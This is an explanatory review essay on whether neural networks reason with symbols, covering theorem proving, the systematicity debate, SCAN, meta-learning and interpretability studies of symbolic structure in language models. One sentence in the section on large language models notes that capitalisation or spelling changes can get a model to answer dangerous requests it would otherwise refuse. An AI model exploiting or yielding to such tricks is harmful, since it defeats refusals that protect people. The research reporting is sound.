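# Whether Neural Networks Can Reason with Symbols, and What the Evidence Implies for Forecasts of Self-Improving AI

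## What separates symbolic reasoning from pattern recognition?

Symbolic reasoning means drawing conclusions by applying explicit rules to discrete symbols, as a student does when solving an equation line by line. Pattern recognition means classifying new things by their similarity to things seen before, as a person does when spotting a friend's face in a crowd. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have built *symbolic programs*, such as theorem provers and logic-based planners, for symbolic reasoning, and *connectionist systems*, or neural networks, for pattern recognition. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted links, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights.

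*Deep Learning for AI* (2021), the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, traces symbolic AI and neural networks to rival ideas of intelligence. Researchers inspired by logic saw step-by-step reasoning as the essence of intelligence and wrote the rules by hand, while those inspired by the brain saw learning from data as the essence and relied on training. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017), by Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, found a similar division in models of the mind, which mostly use logic for high-level thought and networks for lower-level processes. It also pointed out that symbolic and neural systems can, in principle, compute the same things, so the dispute is about what trained networks actually do.

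Forecasters of AI progress care whether neural networks can reason with symbols because designing a better AI system takes many steps that build on one another, from forming a hypothesis to writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. If networks could only match patterns, they could do little of this work, and some forecasts of slow progress were based on that assumption.

### A symbolic program at work

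*Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (2021) includes a primer on automated proof that works through an example. A program starts with the rule "if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z" and two facts: Alice is a parent of Bob, and Bob is a parent of Charlie.

X, Y and Z are variables, which here are placeholders for people. The program looks for a substitution, a list of replacements for variables that makes one of the rule's conditions identical to a known fact. Replacing X with Alice and Y with Bob turns "X is a parent of Y" into the first fact. The program can then remove that condition, leaving a narrower statement: if Bob is a parent of Z, then Alice is a grandparent of Z. Replacing Z with Charlie makes the remaining condition match the fact about Bob and Charlie, so the program removes it too and is left with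 "Alice is a grandparent of Charlie".

The program derived the narrower statement about Bob in one step and used it in the next, which makes this a chain of reasoning rather than two separate look-ups. The chain depends on *variable binding*, which means attaching a particular value to a general placeholder. Once Y is Bob in one condition, it is also Bob in the other.

Logicians call the striking-out step resolution. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) describes two properties of resolution that John Alan Robinson proved in 1965. Resolution is sound, meaning that it yields only statements that follow from the starting ones. It is also refutation complete, meaning that if the starting statements contradict each other, some sequence of resolution steps will expose the contradiction. A prover can therefore prove a statement by assuming its opposite and deriving a contradiction. To show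 that Alice is somebody's grandparent, the prover in the primer adds the statement that she is nobody's grandparent and reaches a contradiction in three steps.

The guarantee does not depend on who Alice is. In *Logic Programming, Functional Programming, and Inductive Definitions*, Paulson and Smith use the same rule with Elizabeth, Charles and William, and read it as a statement about all x, y and z. The rule would work equally well with invented names. Conclusions from one rule can also be used in others. Their program defines cousins as people who share a grandparent, so it can derive that Henry and Beatrice are cousins from a list that gives only people's parents.

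The guarantee has limits. If somebody enters a false fact, the program can reach a false conclusion through valid reasoning. When asked whether Elizabeth and Asterix are cousins, the program answers "no" because it finds no proof, which Paulson and Smith observe is weaker information than a "yes". Completeness guarantees that a proof by contradiction exists for any conclusion that follows, but finding it may take a long time. The program also cannot work out from a family photograph who is whose parent.

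### What the vision networks did

Neural networks excelled at classifying photographs. Each unit in a network receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its link, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. To train a network to classify images, engineers feed it a picture with a known label, measure how far the output is from that label, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this over a very large collection of pictures.

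The units sit in layers, and pixel values enter at the first one. *CNN Explainer* (2020) describes how, in the type of network most common in vision, early layers pick out simple features such as edges, and later layers pick out more complex ones such as car headlights. The last layer gives a score for each possible label, such as "cat".

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a deep convolutional network on 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. It had 500,000 units and 60 million adjustable parameters, nearly all of them weights. On one set of test images, the network's top label was wrong 39.7 percent of the time, and its top five labels didn't include the right one 18.9 percent of the time. Both error rates were well below those of earlier methods. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the field's main contest,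 their entry had an error rate of 16.4 percent, about ten points below the runner-up's, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). Nobody had entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, but most entrants used one in 2013, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) records.

This result was impressive, but it was not evidence of the kind of reasoning in the grandparent example. The network had to assign one of 1,000 fixed labels to a picture in a single pass through its layers. The task did not require a rule that works for any value, or an intermediate conclusion for a later step to use. The test pictures also resembled the training pictures, so recognizing similarities was enough to score well.

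The layers do build complex things out of simple ones. Bengio and colleagues call this a form of compositionality and think it explains why deep networks work so well. But combining wheels and headlights into a car is a different operation from combining two facts about parents. In the family example, the relation "parent of" occurs twice with different people in it, and Bob has to be the child in one fact and the parent in the other. A network could score very well on ImageNet without being able to keep such roles apart.

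The vision results therefore did not settle the question, although some philosophers had argued since the 1980s that networks lacked systematic thought altogether. In a 2021 lecture, Bengio and colleagues wrote that deep learning was most successful at perception, and that its use for tasks requiring a deliberate sequence of steps was still at an early stage. In the same lecture, they noted an exception: the transformer, a newer type of network, had already learned to solve integrals and differential equations in symbolic form.

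### Language models and reasoning models

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. These pieces, called *tokens*, are words or parts of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given a text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

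Most language models are *transformers*, a network design in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the word "bat" starts out with features of both the animal and the sporting tool, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" occurs earlier. Older designs read word by word and had to compress everything they had read into a summary of fixed size. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) liken the transformer's look-ups to the way symbolic programs address memory, because information at one position can direct the model to another. This could help a model recognize that the Bob in one sentence is the Bob in the next.

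A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Since the model rereads its own output, an intermediate result stays available once written. The results in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* support the hypothesis that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" directly, but not if it writes out the steps. A likely reason is that information moves through the layers in one direction, so a fact that is sometimes needed for the first look-up and sometimes for the second must be stored in both early and late layers. The grandparent program stores each fact once and can use it in either look-up.

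A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The most common form of this training rewards the model when its answer passes an automatic check for correctness.

None of these additions puts explicit rules or variables into the network. Keller and Eisenmann contrast language models with SOAR, a symbolic program from the 1980s that stores and manipulates explicit symbols in memory. A language model holds only vectors (lists of numbers), and nothing in its design or training explicitly rewards it for forming symbols. If a language model reasons as the grandparent program does, it acquired the ability as a by-product of learning to produce the right text.

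### Why correct answers do not settle it

Suppose a language model reads the facts about Alice, Bob and Charlie and replies that Alice is Charlie's grandparent. It may have followed the structure of the problem, or it may have used *pattern matching*, which means answering by similarity to examples seen in training. Pattern matching is plausible because textbooks have used this family for decades and models train on trillions of tokens. A hundred more correct answers to near copies of the question would hardly help to show which method the model used.

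New cases are more useful than familiar ones for telling symbolic reasoning from pattern recognition. Griffiths and colleagues imagine learners who hear that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and have to guess which other strings are. One learner thinks of counting and proposes "3,4 -> 5". Another prefers strings that share characters with the example and proposes "3,4 -> 3". Both accept the original string, so they differ only in their guesses about new ones.

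Yet even success on new cases doesn't establish how a system works internally. Griffiths and colleagues argue that logic may correctly describe the problem a system solves, while the process it uses only approximates logic, though very closely. They apply this argument to human minds as much as to networks.

Errors are also ambiguous evidence about whether a model reasons. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), a study of flexible reasoning in models and people, cites earlier findings that models that learned "A is B" often failed to learn "B is A", and that small changes of formatting could shift accuracy drastically. It takes these results to suggest that apparent reasoning may be retrieval from training. But people also make errors that depend on subject matter. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared 46 language models with two groups of people on common-sense questions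 about everyday situations and found similar patterns of reasoning. Inside the models they found both abstract representations and representations tied to particular content, and the content-bound ones produced the human-like answers. The result may not carry over from everyday situations to mathematics. Still, it is hard to argue from this evidence that a content-dependent mistake proves the absence of reasoning, unless one draws the same conclusion about people.

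Reasoning and pattern matching can both contribute to a single answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They traced activity that led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skipped the middle step. When they suppressed the activity for Texas and switched on the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it were only reciting a memorised sentence. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, so the case shows that two-step reasoning can happen inside a network, but not how often it does.

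So "does it reason or match patterns?" is usually a poor question to ask of a whole system. Researchers can instead investigate how much a model relies on each process, and on which problems. Keller and Eisenmann make a related complaint about researchers who treat thought as all-or-nothing and infer from one failed task that the ability is missing.

### Three standards of demonstration

Claims that networks can reason vary in strength, and evidence for one may not support another at all. Three standards distinguish them: behaviour, mechanism and credit.

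**Behaviour** means correct answers to problems that are new to the system. For the grandparent rule, a tester could use invented names, shuffle the facts, add irrelevant relatives or extend the chain by several generations. Griffiths and colleagues ask for tasks sufficiently different from the training data, on terms fair to both humans and machines. This standard may be all that matters to someone who only needs the answers. But outsiders rarely know what a model's training text contained, and a model may pass a narrow test by using a shortcut nobody thought of.

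**Mechanism** means that a process inside the network follows the structure of the problem. If a model identifies Charlie as Alice's grandchild through her child Bob, some intermediate state should represent Bob. If researchers replace that state with the one for Dana, whose child is Erik, the answer should change to Erik. The Dallas experiment has this form. A network can meet the behavioural standard without meeting this one. Keller and Eisenmann describe a framework that allows the same distinction for "understanding", in which a machine may understand by an account that considers only abilities but not by one that requires suitable internal models.

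**Credit** means that the network, not the software around it, does the reasoning. The theorem prover from the 2021 paper combines the two. A neural network scores the statements that the prover might work on next, and the prover uses that score to choose in about nine steps out of thirteen. In the rest, it uses simple rules based on a statement's age and size. Every inference is a symbolic operation such as resolution, so when the prover finds a proof, the network deserves credit for helping guide the search but not for the proof's validity.

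Many current language models also work inside a *harness*, ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. One of the tools may be a *proof checker* such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. The case is harder to judge when symbolic tools are used only in training. Griffiths and colleagues note that today's models learn from computer code, and that symbolic verifiers help train them to reason. It seems fair to count the reasoning as the network's own if no symbolic program runs while the model works out its answer, even though symbolic tools helped produce the ability.

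## Can neural networks combine known parts in new ways?

Someone who learns the verb "sidle" can immediately follow the instruction "sidle twice". Researchers call this ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts *compositional generalisation*. It is about the simplest case of the behavioural standard, since only the arrangement is new. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since 1988 over whether neural networks have the ability.

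### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In that year a philosopher and a cognitive scientist, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the mind cannot be a neural network at the level psychologists describe. With an example that Griffiths and colleagues use to restate it, the argument runs:

1. Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property *systematicity*.
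2. Systematicity is too regular to be an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A symbol system explains it, because it builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule.
4. A neural network does not explain it, because nothing in its design forces a network that can represent one thought to represent the other.
5. Engineers could make a network run a symbol system, but then the symbol system would explain the systematicity and the network would only be the hardware.

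To support the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a native speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. The phrase-book learner may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can also say the other.

The fourth step rests on how networks of the 1980s represented thoughts. Suppose a network has one unit for each word in each role, such as John-as-subject or Mary-as-object. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" then switches on six units. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" switches on the same six, so the network represents both thoughts identically. This is a failure of variable binding, the ability that let the grandparent program keep track of Bob. An engineer could add units for whole thoughts and make sure that every network with a unit for one thought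 also has a unit for its reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this would not explain why nature produces only networks of that kind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not claim that a network can never behave systematically. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the point with a language of just four sentences. A machine could handle this language perfectly by storing a list of all four. But it could just as easily store a list of three, so the list doesn't explain why every speaker has the complete set.

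The argument shows that a network's design does not guarantee systematicity, but it leaves open whether training can produce it. It also implies that if networks have no structured representations, they should have widespread gaps in their abilities, which engineers can look for.

### The replies, and Marcus's prediction

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) rejected the fourth step. They pointed out that connectionists had already made many attempts to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be what divided the two camps.

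According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky conceded that symbol systems are systematic almost automatically, while making a network systematic takes considerable ingenuity. He proposed the tensor product representation, which combines a vector for each word with a vector for its role. Several other researchers built networks to meet the challenge in the following years, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether any of these networks met it. A network that succeeded by encoding symbols was open to the objection in the fifth step.

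Other critics doubted that people are as rule-governed as the argument assumes. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland noted that people struggle to understand sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, and pointed out that people have no trouble with the long chain of clauses in "The House That Jack Built". Neither side had measured how systematic people are on a task that a network could also attempt.

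In 1998 the psychologist Gary Marcus made the dispute more testable. He argued that networks extend a rule to new items only when those items resemble the training items closely enough, whereas a person applies the rule to anything. In his best-known example, a network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it fails to copy the final 1. The unit responsible for the last digit has learned only to stay off, and what the other units have learned about copying does not transfer to it. A person who understands that the output is the same as the input has a rule with a variable in it, so the rule works whatever the last digit is. As *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) explains, if this kind of criticism is right, networks should do worse than people on specific tasks that require compositional generalisation.

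### SCAN

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known test of this kind. SCAN is a miniature language of 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and the network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the older design that reads word by word, and varied which commands they held back for the test.

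| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80 percent | The other 20 percent | 99.8% |
| All that need up to 22 actions | All that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" alone, and other actions in all combinations | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" alone, and other actions in all combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The first result shows that the networks could generalise very well. When trained on only 4 percent of the commands, they were still about 93 percent accurate on the rest. But almost every piece of a test command had occurred in some training command, so a network could succeed by recombining pieces it had already seen.

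"Jump" was different because the networks had seen it only by itself. They had also seen "walk", "walk twice", "run" and "run twice", and anyone who had worked out what "twice" means would know what to do with "jump twice". In a similar test with "turn left", the networks had much more practice, because the action LTURN also occurs in the translations of "walk left" and many other training commands. Even so, one network got "jump right and turn left twice" correct and the shorter "jump right and turn left" wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted this sort of gap.

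The "jump" test may have been unfair, because a network that meets a word only in isolation has little evidence that it behaves like "walk". Lake and Baroni therefore added a few combined "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them, accuracy on the remaining combinations was 38.3 percent, and with 32 it was 88.4 percent. The networks could therefore learn how "jump" combines, but only gradually and from many examples, whereas a rule would have covered all cases at once. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), by other researchers, argued that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), tested only new arrangements of words that the networks had learned well, such as "jump around right". It found considerably more generalisation but, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), still concluded that the networks did not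 learn compositionally.

### Practice at combining

Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for a mechanism that makes networks systematic. Training is an obvious candidate if it rewards the right thing. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) describes meta-learning for compositionality, a method meant to train a network to combine known parts in new ways.

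In each training episode, the network, a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, received up to 14 study examples in an invented language and then had to translate new phrases. In one such language, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the preceding word's circle three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red. "Kiki" swaps the words on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. The meanings and rules changed with each of the 100,000 episodes, so the network could do well only by working out the meanings from the study examples, not by memorising them. Its weights stayed fixed during the test.

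Lake and Baroni gave the same task to people recruited online, providing a measurement that the 1980s debate lacked. The 25 participants whose answers counted gave exactly the right output 80.7 percent of the time. The network averaged 82.4 percent when it sampled its answers at random from its own probabilities, and the most systematic version got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer. On outputs longer than any in the study examples, people scored 72.5 percent and the network 77.8 percent. The human and network figures are close partly because the training data included human-like mistakes at roughly the rate people make them, but imitating mistakes does not explain the perfect score.

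Meta-learning also worked on SCAN, where it reduced a transformer's error rate on the "jump" combinations from 99.27 percent with ordinary training to 0.22 percent. On COGS, a benchmark that requires translating English sentences into logical formulas, it reduced the error rate for new words and word combinations from 6.08 to 0.87 percent.

But the network got every item wrong on SCAN's longer action sequences and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. In a large concession to Marcus, Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but will not by itself enable a standard network to generalize beyond them.

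Two re-examinations in 2026 suggest that the limits are tighter still. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the study examples from the human experiment and generated 100 new test phrases, trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network always got 51 of them right and always got 25 wrong. They also changed the number in the rule "repeat three times". The network could learn to repeat a circle between two and eight times, the range in its training, although it did worse as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat one nine times, or to repeat one once, which is simply copying, the rule that Marcus's network also failed to learn in 1998.

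Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the network from scratch and reached 95.2 percent on the original benchmark. Of the benchmark's 200 test languages, 178 used a combination of three rule forms that had already occurred in training. When the researchers lengthened the phrases from two words to eight, within the training range, accuracy fell from 98.4 to 64.5 percent. At nine words it was 16.3 percent. The network could also answer each half of a two-rule chain correctly but fail to combine the two. It did succeed on new pairings of rule parts that it had practised separately, an ability that Willkomm and colleagues call recombination, as distinct from grasping a rule.

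The comparison with people is limited here because neither team tested human participants on the new phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would handle them, which is plausible, at least for copying a single circle. The network is also tiny and was trained only on these toy languages.

### Where large language models stand

In 2025, Lake, who had helped create both SCAN and the meta-learning method, wrote a broader assessment with Griffiths, McCoy, Pavlick and Webb. They argue that when researchers hold modern networks to the same standards as people, the networks now show the abilities that once seemed to require symbols.

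The evidence for compositionality in language models is partly anecdotal. For example, models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have occurred in training. Productivity, the ability to produce structures not seen before, has been measured. About 67 percent of the sentences written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Language models can also often learn a new task from a few examples in their input, with no change to their weights. This has been compared to meta-learning, since training on varied text also gives a model practice at working out what the current text requires.

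The gaps they list are substantial. Changes in capitalisation or spelling can lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Common patterns in the training data can interfere with systematic reasoning. Models also learn language from trillions of words, while a child needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million. Models trained on that amount are much less impressive. This weakens the claim about learning from few examples, because models learn quickly only after an enormous amount of slow learning.

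Griffiths and colleagues accept that networks show these abilities only after training on language, mathematics and computer code, all of which people produce by using symbol systems. Their results therefore count against the view that a mind must have symbols built in, but they don't show that a network would develop symbolic behaviour without symbol users to learn from. Children also grow up among symbol users, so this point doesn't neatly separate people from machines. For judging what AI can do, the origin of the ability matters less than its range. If large models resemble the small meta-trained network, their range depends on how much of the relevant combining their training covered, which could be a great deal for a model trained on much of the internet.

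Measuring that range is difficult. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that a combination that looks new may already be in a large model's training data, most of which is unknown. It also suggests that many positive results for networks that answer without intermediate steps may come from the way the tests were built. Researchers can avoid the first problem with invented tasks, but older large models did poorly on those. GPT-4 reached only 58 percent on the invented-language task in 2023. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested new combinations of changes to grid patterns, and a meta-trained network with 5.7 million parameters clearly beat GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning model o3-mini. Stronger models have since replaced these commercial models.

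Another way to avoid the problem is to train a network from scratch, so that its training data are fully known. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) did this in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, using a puzzle in which the network must find a series of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that turns one grid of digits into another. Their largest network, with 88 million parameters, solved 79.6 percent of ordinary test puzzles. On puzzles chosen so that moves often cancel or hide one another's effects, it solved 55.3 percent, and only 15.8 percent of the hardest third. The gap remained on puzzles no longer than those in training. It nearly disappeared when the input included every move except the last, which is close to SCAN, where the command spells out the actions. SCAN may therefore have been an easy test in one respect, since it never required a network to find the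 right combination itself.

The type of training seems to matter too. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) found that models rewarded for their final output generalised better to new combinations than models trained to imitate correct outputs, which tended to overfit the most frequent combinations. Reasoning models receive a lot of reward-based training, so one would expect them to do better than GPT-4 did, but this experiment did not test the leading ones.

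Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) write in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that language models can solve superhuman tasks but are still unreliable at combining familiar skills. They propose a harness in which the model writes code to split a long problem into short ones and passes each to a fresh copy of a model. After training on short tasks only, the system handled tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model without the harness improved less. Part of that success should therefore be credited to the software. The leading model in their experiments, GPT-6 Astra, was included only as a reference point and was tested only inside the harness, so the results do not show how well it combines familiar skills by itself.

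## What is found inside networks that solve symbolic tasks?

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates that vector in every layer. Anyone with the model's weights can read these numbers, but there are often thousands per token and none are labeled. To find out whether a network uses symbols internally, researchers first need to know how a vector could represent a symbolic structure. They can then search for that structure, alter it and check whether the network's answers change accordingly.

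### The binding problem

The simplest way to represent a sentence is to give each word a vector and add the vectors. Suppose that "cats" is (2, 1) and "dogs" is (1, 3). Their sum is (3, 4). Adding a vector for "chase" shifts this total by the same amount whatever the word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" end up with the same vector. We can tell from it who is involved, but not who chases whom.

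Cognitive scientists call the difficulty of tying each item to its position the *binding problem*. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out this weakness in the networks of the 1980s. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give examples from outside grammar: 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P". A network could avoid the problem by having a separate vector for every pairing, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, but it would need an enormous number of vectors, and what it learned about cats as subjects would not carry over to cats as objects.

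Smolensky's tensor product representation builds the pairings by a rule instead. Each item, or *filler*, has a vector, and so does each position, or *role*. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). To put a filler into a role, multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a small table. Then add up the tables:

| Pairing | First row | Second row |
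|---|---|---|
| Cats (2, 1) as subject (1, 1) | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Dogs (1, 3) as object (1, −1) | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
| Sum: "cats chase dogs" | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |

For "dogs chase cats", the same procedure gives the rows (3, −1) and (4, 2), so the two sentences now differ. To recover the subject of "cats chase dogs", we multiply each row of its sum by the subject role, number by number, and add the results. The first row gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4 and the second gives 4 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 2. Halving (4, 2) gives (2, 1), the vector for "cats". We halve because the subject role multiplied by itself in this way gives 2. "Dogs" drops out because the subject and object roles multiplied together give 0. The example leaves out the verb, which would need a third role and a third number in each role vector.

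This is variable binding done with multiplication and addition. The role is the placeholder, the filler is its value, and the same procedure works for any filler.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

McCoy and colleagues, with Smolensky among them, investigated whether ordinary networks arrive at this scheme through training, without anyone designing them to use it. Their first example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from that vector. The team trained ten copies, all of which were 100 percent accurate on new lists, and analysed each one in four steps:

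1. They chose a set of roles, such as a letter's position counted from the left.
2. They fitted a tensor product representation to the encoder's vectors, adjusting the filler and role vectors until the two matched as closely as possible.
3. They gave the decoder the fitted vector in place of the real one.
4. They counted how often the decoder still wrote the whole reversed list correctly.

A network might hold the right structure in a stretched, rotated or shifted form, so the fit also allows for these changes. The full formula is W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b. Each f is a filler and each r is its role, ⊗ multiplies them into a table, W stretches and rotates the sum, and b shifts the result.

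When the roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the decoder was right at least 99.98 percent of the time in every copy. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well, but counting only from the left worked poorly, which makes sense because the network starts writing from the last letter. Giving every letter the same role, which recorded the letters but not their order, also worked poorly.

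The formula is flexible, but it does not fit everything equally well. A scheme that defined each letter's role by its neighbours had 729 roles, against 21 for the two-ended scheme, and still did worse. When the team trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, the formula without order fitted reasonably well. The two-ended scheme also worked well across four types of network that copied, reversed or interleaved lists, with average accuracies between 97.3 and 100 percent.

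Language models are harder to test because they have no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the full stop, the first position at which a model has read the whole sentence. They examined Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS 20B, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and trained separate decoders to reconstruct the preceding words from that vector. On simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders made no mistakes with either the real or the fitted vectors. On complex sentences, they did better with the fitted vectors. For a middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 71 percent with the real vectors and 96 percent with the fitted ones. McCoy and colleagues think the models hold the structure in a noisy form and the fit removes the noise.

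The full-stop experiment shows that the information is present in symbolic form, but it doesn't show that the language models use it, because new decoders read the information. The team then ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The problems covered arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, such as working out 7 + −6 × 3, drawing a conclusion from two premises, predicting the output of a short program and putting a sentence into the passive. For each problem, the team replaced the model's vectors in all 25 layers with fitted vectors and let the model write the answer itself. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list called x". Average accuracy on each task was at most about 2.4 percentage points below the model's normal accuracy.

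### Moving "clever"

If the model uses this structure, changing one part of it should change the answer in a predictable way. For the sentence "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers can subtract the table for "clever" as subject adjective and add the table for "clever" as object adjective. GPT-OSS then behaves as if the sentence were "The doctor helped the clever lawyer".

When the task was to put a sentence into the present tense, edits that moved an adjective produced the expected output 98 percent of the time. Swapping two numbers in an arithmetic problem worked 97.8 percent of the time, and moving a letter from one list to another in a program worked 95 percent of the time. The average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 percent. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit, because it shows that the model's answers depend on the structure.

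The edits also showed that the model spreads information about structure over several positions. The researchers could usually replace a word by editing only its own vector, but to move a word to a new role, they also had to edit the vectors of later words.

The model might still have stored each pairing as a separate item, with the formula merely fitted to those items. McCoy and colleagues tested this by fitting the formula without certain pairings. In the letter experiments, for example, they left out every list with C in third place and then tested the formula on lists that had it there. If the networks stored pairings separately, the formula would have no basis for the missing ones and would do no better than chance. With three missing letters and three gaps, chance is one in six. The formula did considerably better than that in every case except one type of network on the interleaving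 task and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

The networks had seen these pairings in training, and only the formula had not. The test therefore shows that the networks' internal code is systematic, but not that they can handle combinations they have never seen. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organise the vectors for the combinations it covers without extending the pattern to others. That would explain how networks can have compositional representations and still fail tests like the "jump" commands in SCAN.

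The method has other limits, most of which its inventors point out. The experimenter has to choose the roles, so the method would miss a structure that nobody thought of. A successful fit may also include distinctions that the network doesn't make, because a formula with more detailed roles than necessary can still reproduce the vectors. And a short symbolic program could solve every task in the study perfectly, so the results may not extend to messier problems.

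McCoy and colleagues argue that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them, as edits that work nine times out of ten suggest. Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed that a successful network would just be hardware for a symbol system. On the newer view, symbols help explain what the network does, but its departures from them also matter.

### Heads that handle variables

Researchers can find a vector with the right structure without knowing how the network produced it. Keller and Eisenmann describe vision scientist David Marr's proposal to analyse any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure and representations it uses, and the physical parts that implement them. McCoy and colleagues cover the representations but not the procedure. They compare this to describing a feather without explaining how feathers grow.

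Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the procedure that Llama3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, uses to solve puzzles made of arbitrary words. In "lamp fork lamp, tree shoe tree, book ring", the pattern is ABA, so the next word is "book". If the pattern were ABB, it would be "ring". Because the words are arbitrary, knowing which words usually occur together doesn't help. The model solved 95 percent of the puzzles. Marcus and colleagues studied rules of this kind in seven-month-old infants in 1999, and researchers have cited such tasks as evidence that people process symbols.

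In a transformer, information moves between positions through *attention heads*, small components that each look up something at other positions. Yang and colleagues identified three groups of heads that work one after another:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words in each complete example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use those marks to predict that the missing item is an A.
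- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that A stands for in the unfinished example, which is "book".

To check that the first group represents the variable and not the word, the team used pairs of puzzles such as "lamp fork lamp" and "fork lamp lamp", where the final "lamp" is an A in one and a B in the other. Copying the heads' output from one puzzle into the other pushed the model towards the answer that fits the rule of the puzzle it came from. Switching off the most important heads in any one group quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas switching off the least important heads in the same layers did so only when almost none were left.

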